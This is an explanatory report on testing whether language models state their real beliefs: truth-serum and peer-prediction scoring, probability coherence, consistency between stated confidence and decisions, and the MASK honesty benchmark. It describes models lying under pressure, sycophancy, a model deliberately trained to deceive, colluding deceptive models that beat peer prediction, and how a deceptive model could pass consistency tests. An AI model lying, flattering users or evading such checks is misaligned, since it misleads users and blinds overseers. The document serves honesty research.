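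The choice of reward also affects the confidence a model reports. Every strictly proper rule gives the best expected score for reporting the true probability, but some penalize a slightly high report less than a slightly low one. Tan and colleagues found that models trained with such rules tended to be more confident than models trained with rules that have the opposite asymmetry. Two models with the same information could therefore report different confidence levels if their trainers chose different rewards.

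Training also produces a different model, which is a problem for an honesty test. A well-calibrated answer from the retrained copy doesn't show what the original believed when it made a false statement. Training is more useful to a developer who wants a model's confidence reports to be reliable from the start, though an evaluator would still have to check that the new reports predict the model's decisions.

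### Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum

A proper scoring rule needs a known outcome, which rules out questions about opinions, private behaviour or facts that nobody can check. In 2004 the behavioural economist Dražen Prelec proposed a method for these cases, the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. An answer then earns

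ln(actual share / predicted share)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Suppose that 60% of a group answers yes and everyone predicted 45%. A yes earns ln(0.60 / 0.45), or about 0.29. A no earns ln(0.40 / 0.55), or about −0.32, because fewer people gave it than the group expected. The score rewards answers that are more common than predicted, which are not necessarily the most common ones.

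Honesty pays under this score because people's own opinions are evidence about other people's. Imagine that a company's staff think either 30% or 70% of them are satisfied with their jobs, and consider the two equally likely. A satisfied employee should now think the 70% figure is more likely, with a probability of 0.70, and predict that 58% are satisfied. A dissatisfied one should predict 42%. If 70% are in fact satisfied, the geometric mean of the predictions is about 53%, so "satisfied" earns 0.28 and "dissatisfied" earns −0.43. If only 30% are satisfied, the two scores swap. The satisfied employee can therefore expect to earn

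- 0.70 × 0.28 − 0.30 × 0.43 = 0.07 for answering honestly
- −0.70 × 0.43 + 0.30 × 0.28 = −0.22 for lying

A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions, so respondents have no reason to distort those either. The proof assumes a large group whose members start from the same assumptions and expect the others to be honest.

The method has had some success with people. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports experiments in which participants said which brand names and scientific terms they recognized, and a third of the items were invented. The score heavily penalized claims to recognize the invented items, and paying participants by their scores made their answers more truthful.

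### One model as a whole group of respondents

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the truth serum to train a model not to give in to users. They gave SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, true-or-false questions, each with a user's opinion, and sampled 64 replies to each. Each reply gave an answer and predicted the percentage of people who would say "true". The truth serum scored each reply against all 64, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring replies more likely. The training did not use the correct answers.

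The researchers then asked 100 new questions with and without the user's opinion. Adding the opinion flipped 23% of the answers before training and 4% afterwards. Accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. Training on examples labelled with correct answers worked slightly better, leaving 1% of answers flipped, and used about one-eightieth as much computing. The truth serum is therefore mainly of interest when nobody has the correct answers.

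Changing the reward showed which parts of it mattered:

| Reward | Change in flipped answers, in percentage points | Change in accuracy under pressure, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Full truth serum | −19 | +13 |
| Score for answers only | +24 | −29 |
| Score for predictions only | −14 | +11 |
| Correct answers | −18 | +17 |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15 | +14 |
| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | +11 | −13 |

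In the experiment, scoring only the answers led the model to give the same answer to every question, for a reason the theory predicts. Without a reward for accurate predictions, the model can keep underestimating how common a popular answer is. That answer then looks surprisingly common and earns a reward, so the model gives it more often.

The success of scoring only the predictions is harder to explain, because that score doesn't depend on the answer. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that the prompt's description of the reward may have discouraged the model from agreeing with the user, or that replies that gave the majority answer may also have made better predictions. They tested neither explanation, so the fall in flipped answers is only weak evidence that the truth serum works on models for the reason Prelec gave.

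Peer Truth Serum needs no predictions. It rewards a reply for matching another one, and rewards it more if the answer has been rare. The robust version rewards matches without this bonus. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the bonus is what reduces sycophancy. But the robust version scores each reply using only two others, so its rewards are much noisier, and that alone could explain why it failed to reduce sycophancy.

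The effect was also less general than it appears from the headline figures. On the same true-or-false test with an ordinary prompt, Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of similar size didn't improve. A Phi-3 model did somewhat better, but the researchers had used the correct answers to choose which version to keep. In longer conversations, all five models held their positions for more turns on average after training, and the increase was statistically significant for three. The researchers ran each experiment only once.

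### Are repeated samples separate respondents?

Prelec's respondents have different experiences, and each person's opinion is a private signal, meaning information that the others don't have. Samples from one model share the same weights and prompt, but Mytsyk and colleagues argue that random choices during reasoning lead the samples to different conclusions, each of which acts as a private signal. A run can't calculate how often the other runs will agree with it, so its own conclusion is evidence about theirs.

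This description of the statistics is reasonable and fits Fortuna and Bertalanič's finding that a model's repeated answers vary almost independently. But the samples add no new facts, and Mytsyk and colleagues accept that their reward would preserve a mistaken belief, though this is not a drawback in an honesty test.

A more doubtful assumption is that the user's opinion affects only the final answer, not the model's own conclusion. Mytsyk and colleagues give examples that support it, in which a reply's reasoning reaches one conclusion and its last line states the opposite. The truth serum could help in such cases. However, Shapira and colleagues' experiments suggest that a single remark often changes how a model assesses the question. The user's view would then be part of the private signals, and a sycophantic answer would score as an honest one.

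The model is also prompted to predict how people would answer, but the score compares this prediction with how the model's own samples answered. Suppose half of the samples reject a popular myth and all predict that 80% of people believe it. "False" then has an actual share of 0.50 against a predicted 0.20 and earns 0.92, while "true" earns −0.47. Some of the training questions were about common myths, so part of the gain in accuracy may have come from the model's knowledge of what people get wrong. The effect should fade as training brings the predictions closer to the samples' answers, but Mytsyk and colleagues didn't measure how quickly that happened.

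### Scoring answers by what they help to predict

The truth serum needs answers that can be counted, such as "true" and "false". Peer prediction is the broader family of methods that score answers against other respondents' answers when the truth is unknown, and some of its members can handle free text. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a judge, which is a separate language model that estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after reading another's. The model whose answer the judge has read earns

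ln(probability after reading) − ln(probability before reading)

If the judge gives model B's answer a probability of 0.20 at first and 0.50 after reading model A's, A scores ln(0.50 / 0.20) = 0.92. If the probability falls to 0.10, A scores −0.69. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can often guess the mistakes others will make, while a false or empty answer helps less in predicting anything. Qiu and colleagues apply the formula to whole replies of several hundred words, so most of what the judge predicts is reasoning.

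To test the score as a training signal, the researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B to deceive, using 50,000 misleading answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over low-scoring ones. This restored most of the accuracy lost to the deceptive training, even though the judge had only 135 million parameters, about one-sixtieth as many as Llama. The usual alternative, asking a judge directly how good each answer is, worked less well, even with a judge of 7 billion parameters.

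Peer prediction also distinguished honest models from deceptive ones when the judge was over 100 times smaller than the models. Judges that graded answers directly did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, presumably because the false arguments persuaded them. A judge in peer prediction only has to predict text, not decide who is right, and the scores depend on whether an answer made its predictions better or worse.

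Surprisingly, the method often worked better with a weaker judge. Qiu and colleagues compare the judge to a juror who hears from an informant. A juror who can solve the case alone gains little from honest testimony and loses little from a lie. A juror who can't has to rely on the testimony, so honest testimony helps much more and a lie does more damage. This widens the gap between the scores of honest and dishonest informants, which makes the lie easier to detect.

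The scores are much less reliable for single answers than for averages over many. With a judge of 360 million parameters, an honest copy of a model outscored a deceptive copy on 54% to 80% of questions, depending on the model. The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across mathematical subjects, close to zero for the humanities, and −0.56 for general knowledge. The general knowledge result is a serious limitation for honesty tests, which often ask about plain facts.

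### Shared errors and coordinated lies

The main objection to both methods is that respondents can predict one another well without being right, as Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found, or without being honest. If several models learned the same misconception from the same websites, or tell the same lie, each one's answer helps a judge predict the others'.

Mytsyk and colleagues reply that the truth serum rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted, rather than answers that most respondents give. Suppose that 60% of respondents wrongly name Sydney as the capital of Australia, and the rest say Canberra. If the group predicted that 75% would say Sydney, because those who know the answer expect others to get it wrong, Sydney scores −0.22 and Canberra scores 0.47. But this depends on some respondents knowing about the misconception. If the group had predicted that only 45% would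 say Sydney, the wrong answer would score 0.29.

For an honesty test, coordinated lies are a more serious problem than shared misconceptions. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that samples in a large group can't raise their average score for answers above the honest level by all following the same rule. But they would score the same as honest samples if every one gave the opposite of its own conclusion. Training that starts from a mostly honest model is unlikely to teach it to do this, because mixtures of honest and reversed answers score worse.

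Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on groups of four models, some of them instructed to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, a single deceptive model scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three scored better. A 360-million-parameter judge still mostly favoured the honest models, though results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The method also worked with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from three different families, which is evidence that it doesn't simply reward similarity to an honest majority. Qiu and colleagues regard collusion as an unsolved problem.

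An evaluator who tests a single model is likely to have the most trouble with truth serums and peer prediction, because if a pressure prompt leads the model to lie, nearly every sample may tell the same lie. Under the truth serum, a group that gives a unanimous answer and confidently predicts it scores exactly zero, which provides no signal for training. Peer prediction has no honest answer to compare with the lie. The evaluator could add honest answers by asking copies of the model the same question with a neutral prompt, but could then compare the two sets directly, without a truth serum.

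## Do a model's stated probabilities match its other answers and its decisions?

Scoring rules and truth serums can't guarantee that a model reports what it believes, so an evaluator also has to compare its answers with other things it says and does. Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.30 chance of being ill. In separate conversations, it puts the chance that the patient has a certain symptom at 0.40, the chance of illness with the symptom at 0.50, and the chance of illness without it at 0.25. Those three answers imply an overall chance of

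0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.35

instead of 0.30. The rule behind this sum is the law of total probability. Coherence of this kind is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards for an internal belief. An evaluator can test it without knowing whether the patient is ill.

### Answers that don't add up

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, including

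- P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)
- P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B)

The models' answers showed the same pattern as people's. Sums with equal numbers of plus and minus terms came out close to zero, while sums with more plus terms came out too high.

One explanation is that respondents pull every probability towards 0.5 before stating it. Suppose a model's credences are 0.40 for rain, 0.30 for cold, 0.10 for both, 0.20 for cold without rain and 0.60 for at least one of the two. If it multiplies each by 0.8 and adds 0.1, it will state 0.42, 0.34, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.58. The first sum is then 0.42 + 0.34 − 0.18 − 0.58 = 0, but the second is 0.42 + 0.26 − 0.58 = 0.10. On this account, the model's credences are coherent, and it distorts them only when it reports them. However, a model that had no credences and answered 0.5 to everything would also produce this kind of pattern.

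The larger models in that experiment were more coherent than the smaller ones, and the best current models are much more coherent still. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven models on problems that required them to infer something the prompt didn't state. In one problem, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to judge from their records whether each source is careful or careless. Potash asked in separate conversations for the chance of closure, the chance that one of the sources was careful, and the chance of closure if that source was careful and if it was careless. In the correct answers, the chances of closure in those two cases, each weighted by the probability of the case, add up to the overall chance: 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

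GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the ones its other answers implied by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Measured in log-odds, the average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.37 for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. For comparison, the gap between 0.30 and 0.35 in the patient example is 0.23 on this scale. The gaps were small in simpler problems that stated every number, and largest in problems that linked several claims and described the evidence in words such as "usually". Longer reasoning didn't help. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, and when Potash reworded a question, the wordings that prompted more reasoning didn't produce more coherent answers.

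Rewording also helps show whether a gap is random. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26. Across three wordings, GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero, whereas many of Gemini's persisted. Averaging repeated answers should therefore help more with GLM, though the estimates are too uncertain to be sure that the models differ.

A large gap between a model's direct answer and the figure implied by its separate answers is a useful warning that the direct answer may be wrong. Across the seven models, direct answers with a gap above 0.5 had 2.2 to 4.8 times the error of those with a gap below 0.1. But you can't tell from the gap alone which number is more accurate. When the gap was above 0.5, the implied figure was closer to the truth than the direct answer 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% of the time for Haiku. The more accurate number also may not be the one the model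 believes.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that stronger models' probabilities are mostly coherent within one conversation but often break the rules of probability across separate conversations, as Jhang's small conjunction experiment also found. Coherence within a conversation is weaker evidence of a stable credence than coherence across conversations, because the model can see its earlier numbers and choose a new one to fit. A model that is lying can also make its numbers fit, so evaluators need to look at what the model does as well.

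### Two tests of statements against actions

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition, then asked for a diagnosis in a separate conversation. The model could diagnose the patient as ill or well, or defer. The four tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of crying and of fever in children. The researchers tested GPT-5 (with minimal and with high reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

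Comparing a model's decisions with its stated probabilities is difficult mainly because decisions depend on preferences as well as beliefs. A doctor who diagnoses an illness at a probability of 0.20 may worry more about missing a case than about a false alarm. Yamin and colleagues' two tests avoid this problem because they assume nothing about which mistakes the model considers worse.

Their first test checks whether the stated probability contains everything the model used to judge whether the patient was ill. If it does, then once an observer knows the stated probability p, learning the action a should reveal nothing more about the patient:

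P(ill | p, a) = P(ill | p)

Suppose a model states a 0.30 probability of illness for each of 100 patients. It diagnoses 50 of them as ill, of whom 22 are, and 50 as healthy, of whom 8 are ill. Since 30 of the 100 are ill, the stated probability is perfectly calibrated. But 44% of the patients it diagnosed as ill actually were, compared with 16% of those it diagnosed as healthy. The model must have used information in its diagnoses that its stated probability left out.

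The size of the failure also matters. An observer who predicts 0.30 for everyone has an average squared error of 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. Predicting 0.44 or 0.16, depending on the diagnosis, reduces the error by 9%, to about 0.19.

The second test checks whether the model's choices shift steadily as its stated probability rises. With only two possible diagnoses, the share of patients diagnosed as ill should never fall as the probability goes up. Deferral complicates this, so the researchers gave each action a score d between 0 and 1 for how much more appropriate it is when the patient is ill. If q is the share of patients who receive each action, the average score

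m(p) = the sum over the actions of q × d

should rise with p. Suppose the scores are 0 for "well", 0.5 for deferring and 1 for "ill". If patients rated around 0.10 receive these actions 80%, 15% and 5% of the time, their average score is 0.125. If patients rated around 0.30 receive them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, theirs is 0.35. The researchers didn't fix the scores in advance. A model fails only if no set of scores makes the average rise, or at least stay level, throughout.

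### Frequent failures, mostly small gaps

The first test failed in all 16 model-task pairs. This table shows the percentage by which knowing the action reduced the squared error in predictions of the patient's condition.

| Task | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.4 | 9.9 | 22.4 | 14.6 |
| Crying | 6.3 | 6.9 | −3.5 | 11.1 |
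| Fever | −0.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Diabetes | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | about 30 |

The improvement was clearly above zero in only eight of the pairings. It averaged about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, compared with 15% for Llama. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the gaps are small for the strongest models. That is a fair summary of the averages but not of the heart disease results, where DeepSeek had the largest gap of the four models.

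A model can fail without hiding anything. Rounding can cause a failure, but rounding to the nearest five percentage points loses too little information to explain the larger gaps. For patients rated 0.30, recovering the lost detail would reduce the squared error by about 0.3% at most. Random variation is a more plausible cause, because the probability and the diagnosis came from separate conversations and a model may reason differently in each. The diagnosis can then add information, as a second opinion would, even if both answers are sincere.

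The models did better on the second test. In nine pairings the average score clearly rose at every step. In another six it was consistent with never falling, and only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the rule. No model showed a clear rise at every step on diabetes. Overall, the models' choices usually moved in the direction their stated probabilities implied, but those probabilities didn't capture all the information the models had used.

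The researchers also tested whether naming a scoring rule changes the answer. One prompt only asked for a probability, and another said the answer would be judged by its squared error. For both GPT-5 settings and DeepSeek, answers to the two prompts differed about as much as repeated answers to the plain prompt did. Llama's answers changed substantially more. The stronger models may already have been giving their best estimates, or they may have ignored a penalty that had no consequences for them.

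A coherence check on the same tasks compared the models' direct estimates with those implied by their separate answers about a further patient characteristic. The two often disagreed, and no model was consistently best. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this check. This is possible because a model can act faithfully on beliefs that are not fully consistent with each other.

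### What passing both tests would prove

Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both tests if and only if its answers and actions match those of some near-rational decision-maker who really believes the stated probabilities. The decision-maker values each action at

U(a, p) = p × u(a, ill) + (1 − p) × u(a, well)

where u is how good the action is in each case. It then chooses the probabilities q of taking each action that maximize

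the sum over the actions of q × U(a, p), minus C(q)

The penalty C adds some randomness to the choices of a decision-maker that would otherwise always take the best action. Better actions are still more likely, but not certain, which is a more realistic description of people and models.

The theorem is impressive because it assumes nothing about the decision-maker's preferences, but this also limits what it can prove. Suppose a model that diagnoses illness halves every credence before reporting it, so that it says 0.40 when it believes 0.80. Each report still corresponds to exactly one belief, so the diagnosis adds no information once an observer knows the report. The model is also still more likely to diagnose illness when its report is higher. If it diagnoses illness whenever its real credence is above 0.50, it will look like an honest model that does so whenever its credence is above 0.25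 because it considers a missed case three times as bad as a false alarm.

Comparing the reported probabilities with the patients' true conditions would show that the reports were too low, but an honest, underconfident model would produce the same result. A model that deliberately deceives could also pass the test by acting consistently on a false probability, and it could defeat Smolin and Wilder's method in the same way. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that passing is closer to failing to disprove the report than to proving that the model believes it.

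### Decisions with stated costs

Telling the model how bad each kind of mistake is removes part of this ambiguity. Smolin and Wilder included such decisions among the 16 outputs they used to infer a model's degree of belief, and presented them in three equivalent ways. One is a bet that wins 4 points if an event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. If the model gives the event probability p, the bet's expected value is 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1, so a model maximizing its expected points should accept when p is above 0.20. The second version tells the model to say yes above 20%, and the third tells it that missing an event is four times as bad as a false alarm, which gives the same threshold.

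They then estimated each model's actual threshold, the inferred belief at which it was equally likely to say yes or no. Of the three models they compared in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra had the thresholds closest to the instructed ones, followed by Qwen3 32B and then the small Gemma 3 4B. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. Risk aversion could explain this difference, but the strongest models showed very little of it.

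Smolin and Wilder also fitted their equations to two of the framings and used them to predict choices in the third. The predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for weaker ones. A weak model can therefore rank patients consistently by how likely they are to be ill but still act on a 20% probability differently from one decision to another. Comparing its stated numbers directly with its choices would overstate how inconsistent its beliefs are.

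Giving a model an explicit threshold for acting would expose one that reports half the probability it actually believes. If told to act when the probability is above 20%, it would start acting once its reported probability passed 10%. But an honest model that misapplied the instruction could show the same pattern. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator can give the model a probability and check whether it chooses the right action.

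In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 probabilities and had it choose actions based on them. Without reasoning, it chose the action implied by the given probability only 87% to 90% of the time, so it had some trouble applying the decision rule. With medium reasoning, its choices were highly reliable. So when the reasoning version's actions disagreed with the probabilities it had reported itself, the more likely cause was that the two relied on different estimates.

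The researchers also measured the loss from each kind of error. Suppose the evidence supports a 0.40 chance of illness, and the loss is 1 for treating a healthy patient and 3 for failing to treat an ill one. Treatment has an expected loss of 0.6 and doing nothing has an expected loss of 1.2, so treatment is better. Treatment is worthwhile only if the chance of illness is above 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25, so a model that reports 0.20 would do nothing if it acted on its report. If it treats the patient anyway, its expected loss is 0.6 lower. This could mean that the model based its decision on a more accurate belief than the one it reported.

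Small models state probabilities that conflict with their other answers and with their decisions. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) first asked Gemma and Qwen models for a probability from the evidence alone, then for a probability and a decision with the costs included. In one example, unnecessary support for a student costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so support is worthwhile when the probability of dropout is above 100 / 1,100, or about 9%. The costs are irrelevant to whether the student will drop out, but the models changed their stated probabilities after seeing costs of this kind. They also made decisions that contradicted their stated probabilities.

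Training the models to keep their original probabilities and choose the actions those probabilities implied made them much more consistent, including on subjects they hadn't seen in training. Such training is useful for a decision-support tool, but less useful for testing whether a model's reports are sincere. It treated the original reports as correct, so a model could learn to act on a misreport just as well as on an honest report.

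### Does confidence cause the choice?

A model's reports and actions can agree without either influencing the other. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tests for a causal link by changing a model's internal state and observing its choices. The models first answered 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions without an option to abstain, then saw the same questions with that option. The main measure of confidence was the token probability of the first answer, which the researchers adjusted to match the model's accuracy.

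GPT-4o was more likely to abstain when its earlier confidence was low, and confidence predicted its choice much better than question difficulty did. It abstained about half the time when its confidence was 77%. The researchers then steered Gemma 3 27B by adding a pattern to its internal activity as it worked. The pattern was the average difference in activity between high-confidence and low-confidence cases. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when steered towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered towards high confidence.

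This is strong evidence that something inside the model controls whether it abstains, but weaker evidence that this internal state is a belief about whether its answer is right. The researchers defined high confidence by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of abstaining, so their steering pattern contained information about the decision it was supposed to cause. They attributed about two-thirds of the effect to a shift in confidence, but their measure of that shift also included the probability of abstaining.

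In a further experiment, the researchers told models to answer only if their confidence was above a given percentage. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose but didn't apply it literally. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. Gemma largely ignored the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the most effective one.

### Confidence and commitment

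Kumaran and colleagues also found that confidence stated in words predicted abstention separately from token probabilities, even though it was worse at identifying correct answers. Kumaran (2026) investigated why in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence, without knowing that they would later decide whether to show each answer to a user or reply "I don't know".

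Kumaran measured how often an answer the model kept had a higher confidence rating than one it withdrew, and how often a correct answer had a higher rating than a wrong one. A score of 0.5 on either measure is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On average, stated confidence scored 0.16 higher for predicting whether the model kept an answer than for predicting whether the answer was correct. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

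One possible explanation is that a model follows a simple rule, such as keeping every answer it rates above 70%. Its ratings would then predict its decisions perfectly, however often the answers were wrong. In the four models tested without extended reasoning, Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted decisions, with a typical score of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than guessing, with a score of 0.49.

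The internal evidence fits this result. A probe applied immediately after Gemma 4 answered, before the model was asked whether to keep its answer, predicted its later decision with a score of 0.94. A similar probe for correctness scored only 0.66. Steering the model along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often it withdrew its answers. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) similarly concludes that stated confidence reflects a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

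Kumaran interprets stated confidence as a sign of how ready the model is to stand by its answer. This is a problem for users who treat the number as the chance that the answer is right. It matters less for an honesty test, because a person's beliefs also predict their actions better than they predict the truth. But readiness to commit can reflect caution as well as belief, which is a harder problem. A model might be equally sure of a medical answer and a football answer but withhold only the medical one. Kumaran's experiments don't separate a mistaken credence from this kind of caution.

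The two studies, which share a lead author, largely agree. Both found that token probabilities tracked correctness better in models without extended reasoning, that stated confidence contained extra information about the coming decision, and that changing an internal state could change that decision. But the earlier paper treats this state as confidence in being right, while the later one argues that stated confidence also reflects a willingness to commit. Neither shows that writing "80%" causes a model to keep an answer, since the number and the decision may both result from the same internal state.

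Other experiments show that this link can break down when the stakes change. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models 1 point for a right answer, none for abstaining and a penalty λ for a wrong answer. Answering is worthwhile only when confidence is at least

λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 10 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if its confidence is above about 91%, and otherwise abstain. On a very difficult exam, one DeepSeek model stated an average confidence of 76%, but when penalties were 10 or more, it made the choice its confidence implied in only 12% of cases. Models almost never abstained, and telling them to use their confidence when deciding made hardly any difference.

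*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports more favourable results. Models' choices about which contracts to accept were approximately rational given their own estimates of success, though somewhat risk-averse. The tasks and models differ, so the studies don't directly contradict each other. Together, they suggest that confidence often influences which answers a model withholds, but that models may not withhold more answers when mistakes have worse consequences. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that the strongest models take stated consequences into account better, at least on the kinds of cases tested.

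### What a mismatch can mean

Suppose a model gives a 0.30 probability that a patient is ill but makes a decision that would be sensible only if the probability were above 0.60. Once the evaluator has ruled out a misunderstanding of the consequences of each choice, three main explanations remain.

The model may have misreported its belief. If so, other decisions that depend on the patient's condition should also imply a probability above 0.60, and only the stated number should disagree with them. The misreport need not be deliberate, since post-training could have taught the model to give cautious numbers. Changing the reason for asking can help detect a misreport. If the model gives 0.65 to a neutral prompt and 0.30 only when a low number would please someone, a misreport becomes much more likely.

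Alternatively, separate processes may produce the statement and the decision. The model would then give 0.30 however the evaluator asked, but keep acting as if the chance were above 0.60. Sun and colleagues found that training models only on decisions improved their actions without similarly improving their stated beliefs, so the two can develop separately. Freedman and Toni found a related split between models' choices and their explanations of those choices. A simple equation fitted to a model's past choices predicted its new ones 80% of the time, but the factor the model named as most important matched the equation's most important factor only 61% of the time. If statements and decisions are separate in this way, an evaluator can't assume that either number is the model's real belief, or conclude that the statement is insincere.

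The third possibility is that the model has no single belief about the patient. It might answer 0.30, 0.55 and 0.70 to three wordings of the same question, and its decisions might change with the framing or with each new line of reasoning. The average of those answers would be precise but predict very little. The best way to detect such inconsistency is to repeat both the question and the decision in several wordings and in fresh contexts. An evaluator should do this before interpreting any single mismatch as evidence of a hidden belief.

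## Can elicited beliefs show that a model is lying?

An honesty test gives a model a reason to say something false, then compares its reply with what it says when it has no such reason. The test treats the second answer as the model's belief, so it can be no more reliable than the questions used to elicit that answer. AI companies including Anthropic and xAI report results from one such test, MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge), which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in 2025.

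### Lying, honesty and accuracy

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, with the intention that the listener accept it as true. A model is honest to the extent that it doesn't lie, and accurate to the extent that its beliefs match the facts. Suppose a model believes that the US poverty rate in 2020 was 8%, when it was 11.4%. If the model says 8%, it is honest but inaccurate. If it says 11.4% because a user has pressured it to give a higher figure, it has lied, even though the statement is true.

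Accuracy tests don't measure honesty, though developers often report them as if they did. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Models trained with more compute tended to know more but also to lie more, so an accuracy test would have ranked many less honest models above more honest ones.

MASK uses human-written scenarios in which a false reply would plausibly mislead someone, such as a press statement or a grant proposal, but it doesn't measure intent directly. Ren and colleagues left out obvious fiction and matters of opinion. They also avoided prompts that claim "new evidence", because these might change what the model believes. The test covers only false statements, so a model can mislead by omission without lowering its score.

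### How MASK works

Each of the 1,500 test items concerns a claim with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model replies once to a pressure prompt.
2. The evaluator separately asks a direct, neutral question about the claim three times.
3. If the claim is a yes-or-no matter and the three answers agree, the evaluator asks two related questions to see whether the model's other answers fit.
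4. A second language model, the judge, reads every reply and records which version of the claim it supports. A program then compares the pressured reply with the neutral ones.

One direct question is whether visitors can see living woolly mammoths at San Diego Zoo. A model that says no should give matching answers to the related questions. If its answers conflict, or it doesn't know, the evaluator records "no belief", and nothing it says under pressure counts as a lie. The judge also treats a noncommittal reply, such as "some people say", as evasion, not a lie.

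For one type of item, the evaluator asks no neutral questions. The pressure prompt supplies the facts, for instance by telling the model about a security breach, and the evaluator assumes that the model believes them. This type makes up 27% of the 500 private items, according to Scale Labs' public leaderboard page, *MASK*.

Ren and colleagues checked the judge by labelling 150 examples by hand, and the automated result matched their labels in 86.4% of cases. An error rate of 13.6% is tolerable when models lie on a third of the items, but for a model that lies on 5%, the errors could outnumber the lies. The judge may make fewer mistakes on such a model, however, because most of its replies are clearly honest.

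### What the scores show

The usual honesty score is the share of all items on which the model didn't lie, so evasion and "no belief" both raise it. Suppose two models each lie on a quarter of the items where they have a clear belief. One has a clear belief on 80 items out of 100 and lies on 20, for a score of 80%. The other has a clear belief on 60 and lies on 15, for a score of 85%. Scale Labs report that evasion and "no belief" together make up roughly 25% to 35% of replies.

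A normalized score avoids part of this problem by leaving out the items where the model has no clear belief. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives normalized scores of 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and around 45% for the programming model Code World Model and similar models.

In 2025 most leading models lied often. Ren and colleagues' 2025 figures show that none of the models they charted gave an explicitly honest reply on more than 46% of items. Many 2026 models score much better. Mashable's *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026) gives Anthropic's figure for that model, and *Honesty & Hallucinations* gives the one for Claude Mythos Preview. The Grok figures come from xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) and *Grok 4.6 Model Card*.

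| Model | Year of result | Share of items on which it lied | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 2025 | 63.0% | Original |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 44.5% | Original |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 26.6% | Original |
| Grok 4.20 | 2026 | 27% | Modified by xAI |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | 8.3% | Run by Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | 4.6% | Run by Anthropic |
| Grok 4.6 | 2026 | 1.9% | Obvious role-play doesn't count as lying |

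The last row isn't comparable with the others because xAI changed the grading between Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.6, and it gives no score for Grok 4.6 under the old rule. Progress also hasn't been steady. Claude Opus 4.5 lied on 4.6% of items, fewer than its successors Opus 4.6 and 4.7. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, that model was less honest on MASK than every Claude model since Mythos Preview.

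The two companies' explanations show that a MASK score is hard to interpret, because it partly measures how a model handles instructions, and better obedience may move it either way. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing to go along with system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. For example, the model wrote that the moon landing was faked, even though its reasoning described the claim as false and "low-harm". xAI suggests that Grok 4.20 improved on its predecessor because it follows instructions better.

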